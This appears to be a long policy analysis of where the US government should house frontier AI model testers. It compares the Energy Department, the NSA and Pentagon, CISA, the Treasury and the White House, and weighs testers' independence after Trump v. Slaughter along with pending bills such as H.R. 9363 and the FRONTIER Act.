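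Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, nevertheless chose the Energy Department in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models would have to join a testing programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. A company that released such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, but the bill did not set a pass mark for the tests. The department would have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

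The bill would let the department demand models from companies, which its partnerships do not. But the department would also be threatening those companies with fines while asking for their help with science. Congress had not passed the bill when Trump signed his order eight months later, and the order does not name the Energy Department. However, a memorandum he signed three days after the order gives the department a role in helping companies secure their data centres, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this role could include joint testing.

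### The NSA and the Pentagon

The NSA is the obvious place to test for hacking ability because it knows how foreign governments attack and defend their networks. Civilian testers don't have these secrets, so they cannot build tests from them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to "red-team" the top models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. That is probably too strong, since NIST's centre and its British partner assessed Kimi K3 within a week.

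The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models" on the market and would "take advantage of that". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

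This gives the NSA a strong reason to measure hacking ability accurately, which a department that only promotes AI would lack. But it gives the agency much less reason to tell anyone else about the ability or to want a developer to remove it.

For years, the NSA has had to choose between telling manufacturers about flaws in their software and keeping quiet so it can use the flaws to break into foreign computers. In 2017 someone leaked EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and was blamed on North Korea by the US government. The NSA had warned Microsoft before the leak, but reportedly only after using the flaw for about five years. Under a White House policy published later that year, officials from several departments weigh such decisions together. Tests of AI models will produce many more flaws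 that require these decisions, and Trump's order does not require the NSA to send the ones it finds to the Treasury's clearinghouse.

The NSA's handling of a recent discovery was more encouraging. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency and NIST's centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA could have tried to keep this for its own use, but on 2 December 2026 it publicly urged organisations to switch to newer encryption methods, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

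The NSA behaved better here than it did with the random number generator it gave NIST. But the weakness threatened American secrets as well as foreign ones, and several companies already knew about it, so the agency had little to gain from silence. It would have more reason to stay silent about a flaw that only it knew about.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly "rejected or pulled back" several models. Just Security argues that the government cannot make its approval compulsory without authority from a statute, which Trump's order does not invoke. The main drawback of choosing this host is that outsiders cannot check whether the companies agreed to the delays or whether the delays were wise.

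The NSA belongs to the Defense Department (the Pentagon), which Trump has renamed the War Department. The Pentagon is also a major customer for AI. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies, including Anthropic. During later negotiations it demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers that an enemy might exploit.

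Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

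A developer in a similar dispute might well hesitate to give the NSA an unreleased model. The Pentagon could use a bad test result to pressure the company in contract talks, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real danger from a pretext. They might also doubt a good result for a model that the military had already deployed.

The dispute did not end all cooperation. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos, and Anthropic still told the agency about its work on encryption. Both sides evidently thought some security matters were too important to drop. A military buyer also has reason to want honest tests, since a faulty model could get soldiers killed.

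The Pentagon has an office meant to protect weapons testers from pressure by the armed services that buy the weapons. Congress created it in 1983 because critics thought the services were too easy on weapons they wanted. The office oversees realistic tests of new weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The law kept the office in existence but did not prevent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering cuts of about half its staff in 2025.

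In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using the Pentagon's buying power to learn more about AI companies. Their bill would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, among other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to:

- report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours
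- report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that what they have told the Pentagon is still accurate.

This could produce useful information without a new regulator, but it would work only on companies that sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic might not be covered, since the Pentagon left it out of the agreements announced with eight other companies in May. The reports would also go to a department that has become less open about its own AI work. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the department's main AI office recently removed all but two of its leaders from its website.

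### CISA, the Treasury and the White House

CISA's best qualification is its contact with those who would have to defend themselves against a model that can hack. Trump's order directs it to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA could therefore turn a finding into practical advice more easily than the NSA could. But it is short of staff after the 2025 cuts, and it has no particular knowledge of biology or nuclear weapons.

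The Treasury has a more influential secretary, good contacts with banks, and the power to administer sanctions. Harvard Law Review discusses sanctions as a possible alternative to the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. But the Treasury is not an AI testing institution, and it did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Treasury secretaries also worry about markets, which gives them a reason to fear alarming news. Rumours about AI and encryption unsettled the stock market in the days before the NSA's warning.

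A tester in the White House would be closest to the president. In October 2026 Trump announced a group to lead his AI policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so a secret finding now has a short route to the president.

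The White House would still have to borrow most of the specialists. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and was approving models by an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan served the other party, but the administration's secrecy leaves outsiders little evidence to rebut him. When officials presented the final framework to companies in August, they did not let anyone photograph it, so participants have had to rely on memory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

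Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, raises the possibility that a president could give early access to one political party and not the other. It gives no evidence that this has happened. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to spot.

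The White House also promotes the industry. On the day officials told developers the tests would not cover open models, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth" (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The two events may be unconnected, but the same office was consulting on the tests while trying to win customers for models the tests left out.

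Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told Fortune (2026) that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". That argument counts against the NSA and the White House. It only partly favours the Energy Department, because much of the work at its weapons laboratories is also secret.

### If a popular model could help make a biological weapon

Trump's order would not require anyone to test whether a popular American model gives serious help with a biological weapon, because its classified tests cover only hacking. The August framework may be broader, since it refers to national security risks in general, but its vague definitions make this hard to tell.

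Testers could not make a weapon to check the danger, so they would run an uplift study on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. If 12 of 20 volunteers succeeded using the model and 5 of 20 succeeded using only an internet search, the model would appear to have raised the success rate from 25% to 60%, or by 35 percentage points. But with so few volunteers, the true increase could plausibly be between about 6 and 64 points.

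The Energy Department's laboratories could run this study well, because they have biologists, secure premises and clearances. NIST's centre could probably run it with outside experts, if it could afford them. The Pentagon would have to use its biological defence laboratories rather than the NSA. Homeland Security also has a biological defence laboratory, but it is not part of CISA. The Treasury and the White House would need to ask another department to run the study.

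The host would also affect who learned the result. NIST's centre would normally tell the developer and the TRAINS task force, which includes several security agencies. Energy officials could tell the developer through their existing partnerships, but might have to leave out secret details. If the Pentagon applied the order's rule for hacking tests, the developer would hear only "as appropriate". That would be a serious weakness, because the developer could act fastest. It could tighten the model's filters within days, retrain it more slowly, or withdraw it.

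None of the candidate hosts has a clear power to make a developer do this. Commerce could try export controls again, as it did with Fable and Mythos in June. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says Commerce reportedly acted then because Amazon had told officials how a user could get past the model's safeguards. So the government can act quickly on a warning that did not come from its own testers. But Harvard Law Review describes export-control law as a strained fit for that case, and a company might challenge a second attempt in court.

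The government could also make the weapon harder to build without changing the model, for instance by asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. This would also help if someone used a different model, including a foreign one. But health and science officials would need to know about the finding, and the NSA might not be able to tell them everything.

Every host would at first have a good security reason to keep the result quiet, but that reason would weaken greatly once the developer fixed the problem. Other reasons would last longer. Commerce wants to export American AI, the Energy Department wants help with science, the Treasury wants calm markets, and the White House wants to stay ahead of China. The Pentagon might itself depend on the model. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export controls, so a tester there who reported a danger could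 deprive colleagues of a tool. CISA would probably have the least reason to hide the result, but it could contribute less to the test than any other host.

An official who disliked the finding could ask for a larger study instead of suppressing it, because the estimate is so uncertain (6 to 64 points). That might be good science, but the public would keep using the model while the testers looked for more volunteers.

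### How the candidates meet a tester's needs

The Energy Department looks best for testing dangers that require a broad range of scientists, and the NSA looks best for testing hacking. Neither has a clear advantage in reporting unwelcome results about commercial models. The ratings describe conditions in December 2026, many of which Congress could change by law.

| Need | Energy | NSA and Pentagon | CISA | Treasury | White House |
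|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Fair: partnerships, but no role in the order | Strong: central role in the order | Weak: no access to Mythos in April | Fair: shares in designing the tests | Strong: can ask company heads directly |
| Skilled staff at competitive pay | Strong in science; contractors have more freedom over pay | Strong in hacking | Weakened by cuts | Few AI testers | Few AI testers |
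| Computing power | Strong | Strong | Limited | Limited | Would have to borrow it |
| Security clearances | Strong, including nuclear weapons secrets | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong, for a small staff |
| Trust of developers | Fair: also their partner | Mixed: also their customer, and in court with one of them | Good: used to offering voluntary help | Largely untested | Mixed: unpublished rules |
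| A hearing among decision-makers | Good: a cabinet secretary | Strong on security matters | Weak: must go through the homeland security secretary | Strong under Bessent | Strongest |
| Freedom to report unwelcome results | Fair: a tradition of candour, but many secrets | Weak: most findings stay secret | Fair: used to publishing warnings, but Trump fired its first director | Untested | Weak: politics is closest |

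## Can a testing body be independent, and should it have powers?

Every US department that could host AI testers answers to a president who may dislike their findings. For most of the past century, Congress usually handled this kind of problem by creating an independent agency, whose heads the president could dismiss only for reasons stated in a statute. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection is unconstitutional for an agency that enforces the law. Congress can still protect testers in other ways, but the more power it gives them, the easier it will probably be for a president to dismiss their leaders.

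### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it describes. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required that consent.

Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was more like making rules and judging cases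 than executing the law. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members had similar protection.

From 2010 the Court narrowed the exception. In 2020, for example, it refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued.

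On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. He concluded that officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. He added that independence often makes agencies more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution doesn't mention a general power of removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

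On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would not have.

### What could a new AI commission expect?

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court holds that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases internally or sues on the government's behalf. An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would do some of these things, so the president could dismiss its members at will. The president can very likely do the same at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Trump dismissed its former chairman in 2025.

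A commission that did nothing but test models with the developers' consent and publish the results would have a better case for independence. The Court said that not every office has executive power, and cited its 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*. That decision let a commission partly chosen by congressional leaders gather and publish information, because a congressional committee could do the same, but barred it from enforcing the law. Still, Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts's examples of offices without executive power were courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. Trump has also dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which mainly investigates and advises.

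A less senior tester might be easier to protect from dismissal. The head of a small centre inside a department is probably an "inferior officer", someone who works under an official who reports to the president. The Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of such officers when a department head appoints them. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not say whether those precedents still hold, or whether the president can now dismiss inferior officers directly. Congress could reasonably write such a limit into a law on AI testing, but shouldn't rely on it.

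Congress could also employ the testers itself, as it does the auditors of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Testers at GAO could therefore report dangers but not order a developer to do anything. They would probably also find it harder to get secrets from the intelligence agencies.

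The Congressional Research Service lists procedural protections that *Slaughter* leaves in place. Congress can require the Senate's consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for a decision (a quorum), or more than a simple majority. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party. If every decision needs four votes, at least one member of the other party must agree. But if the president dismissed the two members from the other party and left their seats empty, the remaining three could not decide anything. That deadlock might stop a bad regulation, but it would also stop an unwelcome test report. The Election Assistance Commission's long periods without a quorum similarly delayed better guidelines for voting machines. An AI commission would be less vulnerable to deadlock if its staff could test and publish without a vote.

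### Four ways to set up the testers

The table shows who would control a tester under each of the main designs.

| Design | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, or fees on developers | The president, at will if the commission has executive power | The commission |
| Separate agency inside Commerce | The commerce secretary or the president, depending on the law | Congress, through Commerce's budget | The secretary or the president | The agency, usually with the department's approval |
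| FFRDC | The organisation that runs it | Commerce, under a contract | The operator; Commerce can also end the contract | The centre, on terms set by the contract |
| Accredited or licensed private testers | Their own owners or boards | Developers, directly or through a shared fund | The government can withdraw a licence; a developer that chose its tester can replace it | The developer or the tester, as the law requires |

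A separate agency inside Commerce would give the testers a higher rank than they have in NIST, and its head could report directly to the secretary. But it would not protect them from the secretary or reduce the department's interest in exports.

An FFRDC would have more freedom over pay because it is privately run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor one. According to the paper, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. A prototype lab with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

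The president could not directly dismiss the laboratory's scientists, because they would work for the operator. But Commerce would set the research goals and decide whether to renew the contract, which would normally last up to five years. Setting up recent centres took about 18 months, which is a long time in AI. NIST's testing centre would oversee the laboratory, so the centre would still need enough experts to judge the laboratory's work.

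The federation also says the laboratory could help promote American exports and decide which AI models might need export controls. Promoting exports would give the testers a reason to want favorable results for American models, and helping decide on controls might make developers reluctant to show them anything, especially after the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Congress or Commerce could keep the flexible hiring and drop both tasks.

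Private testers can also pay well, and several can compete. Their main weakness is that the company they judge may be their customer. In a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, respondents worried that auditors could become captured by the companies that hire them (NTIA, *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, 2024). Boeing's engineers were in a similar position when they checked its aircraft for the FAA.

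The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making auditors more independent by preventing developers from choosing them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor could then give a bad report without losing the next contract. But a developer that disliked its auditors could presumably leave the scheme, unless Congress made the fees compulsory.

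The federation cites *Slaughter* as one reason to rely on private auditors, since the ruling makes federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the president could probably dismiss its head. The head could then favour friendly auditors. Favouring them would still be slower and more visible than stopping a report with a phone call, because the clearinghouse would have to accredit firms against published standards.

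### What H.R. 9363 would change

Several members of Congress want to put NIST's testing centre into law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. It would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in Commerce or make it an agency of the department. Transformer reports that some legislators have also discussed the Energy, War and State departments as hosts, but the study does not cover them.

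The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. This is twice the centre's regular budget but less than a quarter of what Britain's AISI gets. Congress would also have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a procedural rule limited the committee to $20 million.

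The centre could also hire 15 experts outside the normal pay scales, at salaries up to the vice president's. Fifteen people is about half its present staff, and Obernolte wanted to remove the cap. Participation would remain voluntary for companies, and the centre would have no power to regulate.

Measured against the centre's troubles since 2025, the bill does more to get the testers a hearing than to protect what they say.

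| Past trouble | What the bill provides | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The commerce secretary changed the centre's name and purpose | The law fixes both for five years | Yes |
| The White House removed one director after four days | The secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or limit on dismissal | No |
| The White House told the centre to stay out of meetings with other agencies | The director must be included in White House discussions of AI policy among agencies | Largely, if the White House obeyed |
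| Officials halted reports on AI models | The director "may" publish evaluations | Probably not |
| The centre had little influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable | The director may send findings directly to the National Security Council | Partly |
| The centre had a small budget | The bill authorises twice as much | Partly |

The bill's confidentiality clause could cause a new problem, because the centre could not publish any information from a company without that company's consent. The bill doesn't say clearly whether this covers the results of tests that used such information. If it does, American developers could veto reports on their own models, while the centre could still publish reports on Chinese models that anyone can download. This would make the existing imbalance in the centre's publications permanent.

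Federal, state and local governments also could not use a company's information to regulate the activity it relates to. If the law had applied in June 2026, Anthropic might have argued that Commerce could not base export controls on what the company had shown the testers. Commerce could still have acted on a warning from another source, such as the one it reportedly received from Amazon.

The provisions would expire five years after becoming law. This would make Congress reconsider the arrangement as AI changed, which is sensible. It would also give companies a set time to lobby for a weaker centre, and make jobs there less attractive as the expiry date approached.

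### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9363 shares its main purpose with a much broader proposal from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That proposal, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft dated 2 June. According to Roll Call, it would have put the testing centre into law with $100 million a year for three years, plus licence fees. The centre's authority would then have ended. Transformer says the draft would also have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it within Commerce.

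The centre would have become partly a regulator. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes its role in licensing "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. The auditors would have had access to company materials and reported to the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some in the industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most Democrats disliked the limits on state laws. The sponsors had not introduced the full draft by July, and tried to pass parts of it separately.

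One of those parts is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with one national standard. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would license the private auditors. The bill does not give this job to the centre in NIST.

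The strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Their audits would work like this:

1. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to the records, staff and systems it needs. The audit covers models that the company uses internally as well as those it releases.
2. At least every six months, the auditor sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
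3. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about any problems. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer publishes a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must explain what it removed, and the under secretary can review a disputed deletion.
5. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

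A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. The secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development or use for up to 45 days. After a written finding, the secretary could issue renewable 90-day orders and would have to publish them. The developer could request a hearing and later go to court.

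Nobody else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore have found it harder to improvise as it did with Mythos and Fable, unless it claimed a different reason.

The bill has two main weaknesses as a safeguard against suppressed findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though the under secretary must write rules against conflicts of interest. If the secretary receives an urgent warning and does nothing, the bill does not require anyone to tell the public.

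Neither bill was close to becoming law in September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees in July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still seeking a committee vote in late August (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

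### Should testers be able to demand access?

The best reason for compulsory access is that voluntary cooperation can end suddenly. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers, the testers had no legal power to insist on access, unlike the EU's AI Office. Voluntary testing also burdens the companies that agree to it, since a developer that refuses can save several weeks before a launch, even though its models may need testing most.

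One argument against giving a testing body enforcement powers is that a developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a law could specify. If the developer expected a fine, it would sensibly have its lawyers review each answer.

Whether voluntary testers or testers with legal powers find more flaws depends on how deep their access is and how many flaws are in the models of developers that refuse voluntary testing. Suppose that five developers' models have 20 serious flaws each, or 100 in total, and one developer refuses voluntary testing. Voluntary testers get deep access to the other four developers' models and find 80% of their flaws, or 64. Testers with legal powers get shallower access to all five and find 60% of the flaws, or 60. But if the developer that refuses has 50 of the 100 flaws, voluntary testers find only 40, while testers with legal powers still find 60.

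By May 2026 five leading American developers had agreements with the NIST centre, so refusal was not its biggest problem. The power to compel access would matter more if one of them withdrew, or if a careless new company reached the frontier. A tester could keep this power in reserve and usually rely on agreements. Some companies would be more guarded just because the power existed, but this would probably do less harm than frequent formal demands.

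### Should testers be able to block a release?

A tester that can block a release is hard to ignore. The NIST centre tested Anthropic's model in June 2026, but others largely made the decision. If the centre's approval had been compulsory, officials and the company would at least have had to respond to its findings.

But the power to approve models would also change the tester's interests. If it approved a model that later caused a disaster, people would blame the tester as well as the developer, so it would have reason to demand more evidence than it needed before a release and to play down flaws that appeared afterwards. The NTSB avoids this problem because it does not approve the aircraft whose accidents it investigates.

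If a tester could delay products, companies and presidents would have much more to gain from influencing it. After *Slaughter*, a president could also dismiss its head more easily than the head of a body that only reports. Test results can also be very uncertain, as in the example of a biological weapon. A body that only reports can give a wide range, but one that approves models has to decide yes or no.

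These arguments count much more against a power to block releases than against a power to demand access. Congress could give testers access and let someone else decide about releases, as the FRONTIER Act does with private auditors and the commerce secretary. The tester would then have less reason to prefer a particular result. But the findings would have to be guaranteed to reach the person who decides, and that person should have to give written reasons for refusing to act.

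### Which safeguards would protect the findings?

A fixed term for the head of the testing body would offer limited protection. It would make an early dismissal more obvious, and a Senate vote on the replacement would let senators ask why it happened. A law could also require notice to Congress before a dismissal. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

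A separate budget would stop a department from spending the testers' money on something else. Fees on developers could also reduce the need to ask Congress for money every year, as long as companies could not withdraw them after a bad result. But an agency's own head can undermine this protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress, and in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to take the next payment.

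Limits on how regulators use test data can make companies more open. The FAA's experience with volunteered safety information suggests this works. H.R. 9363 goes too far, because it might prevent the government from acting on a danger that a test revealed. A narrower rule could protect a company from fines for problems it disclosed, but let officials use the information to stop serious harm.

Requiring the testers to publish would probably do the most to protect their findings. H.R. 9363 makes publication optional, so an official could stop a report without breaking any law. Congress could require a public summary within, say, 90 days of a model's release, which would usually give the developer time to fix the flaws first. The testers could leave out dangerous details but would have to explain each omission and send the full report to Congress. Someone outside the department would need to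 check the omissions, because a secretary who wanted to hide an embarrassing result could otherwise call it a security risk.
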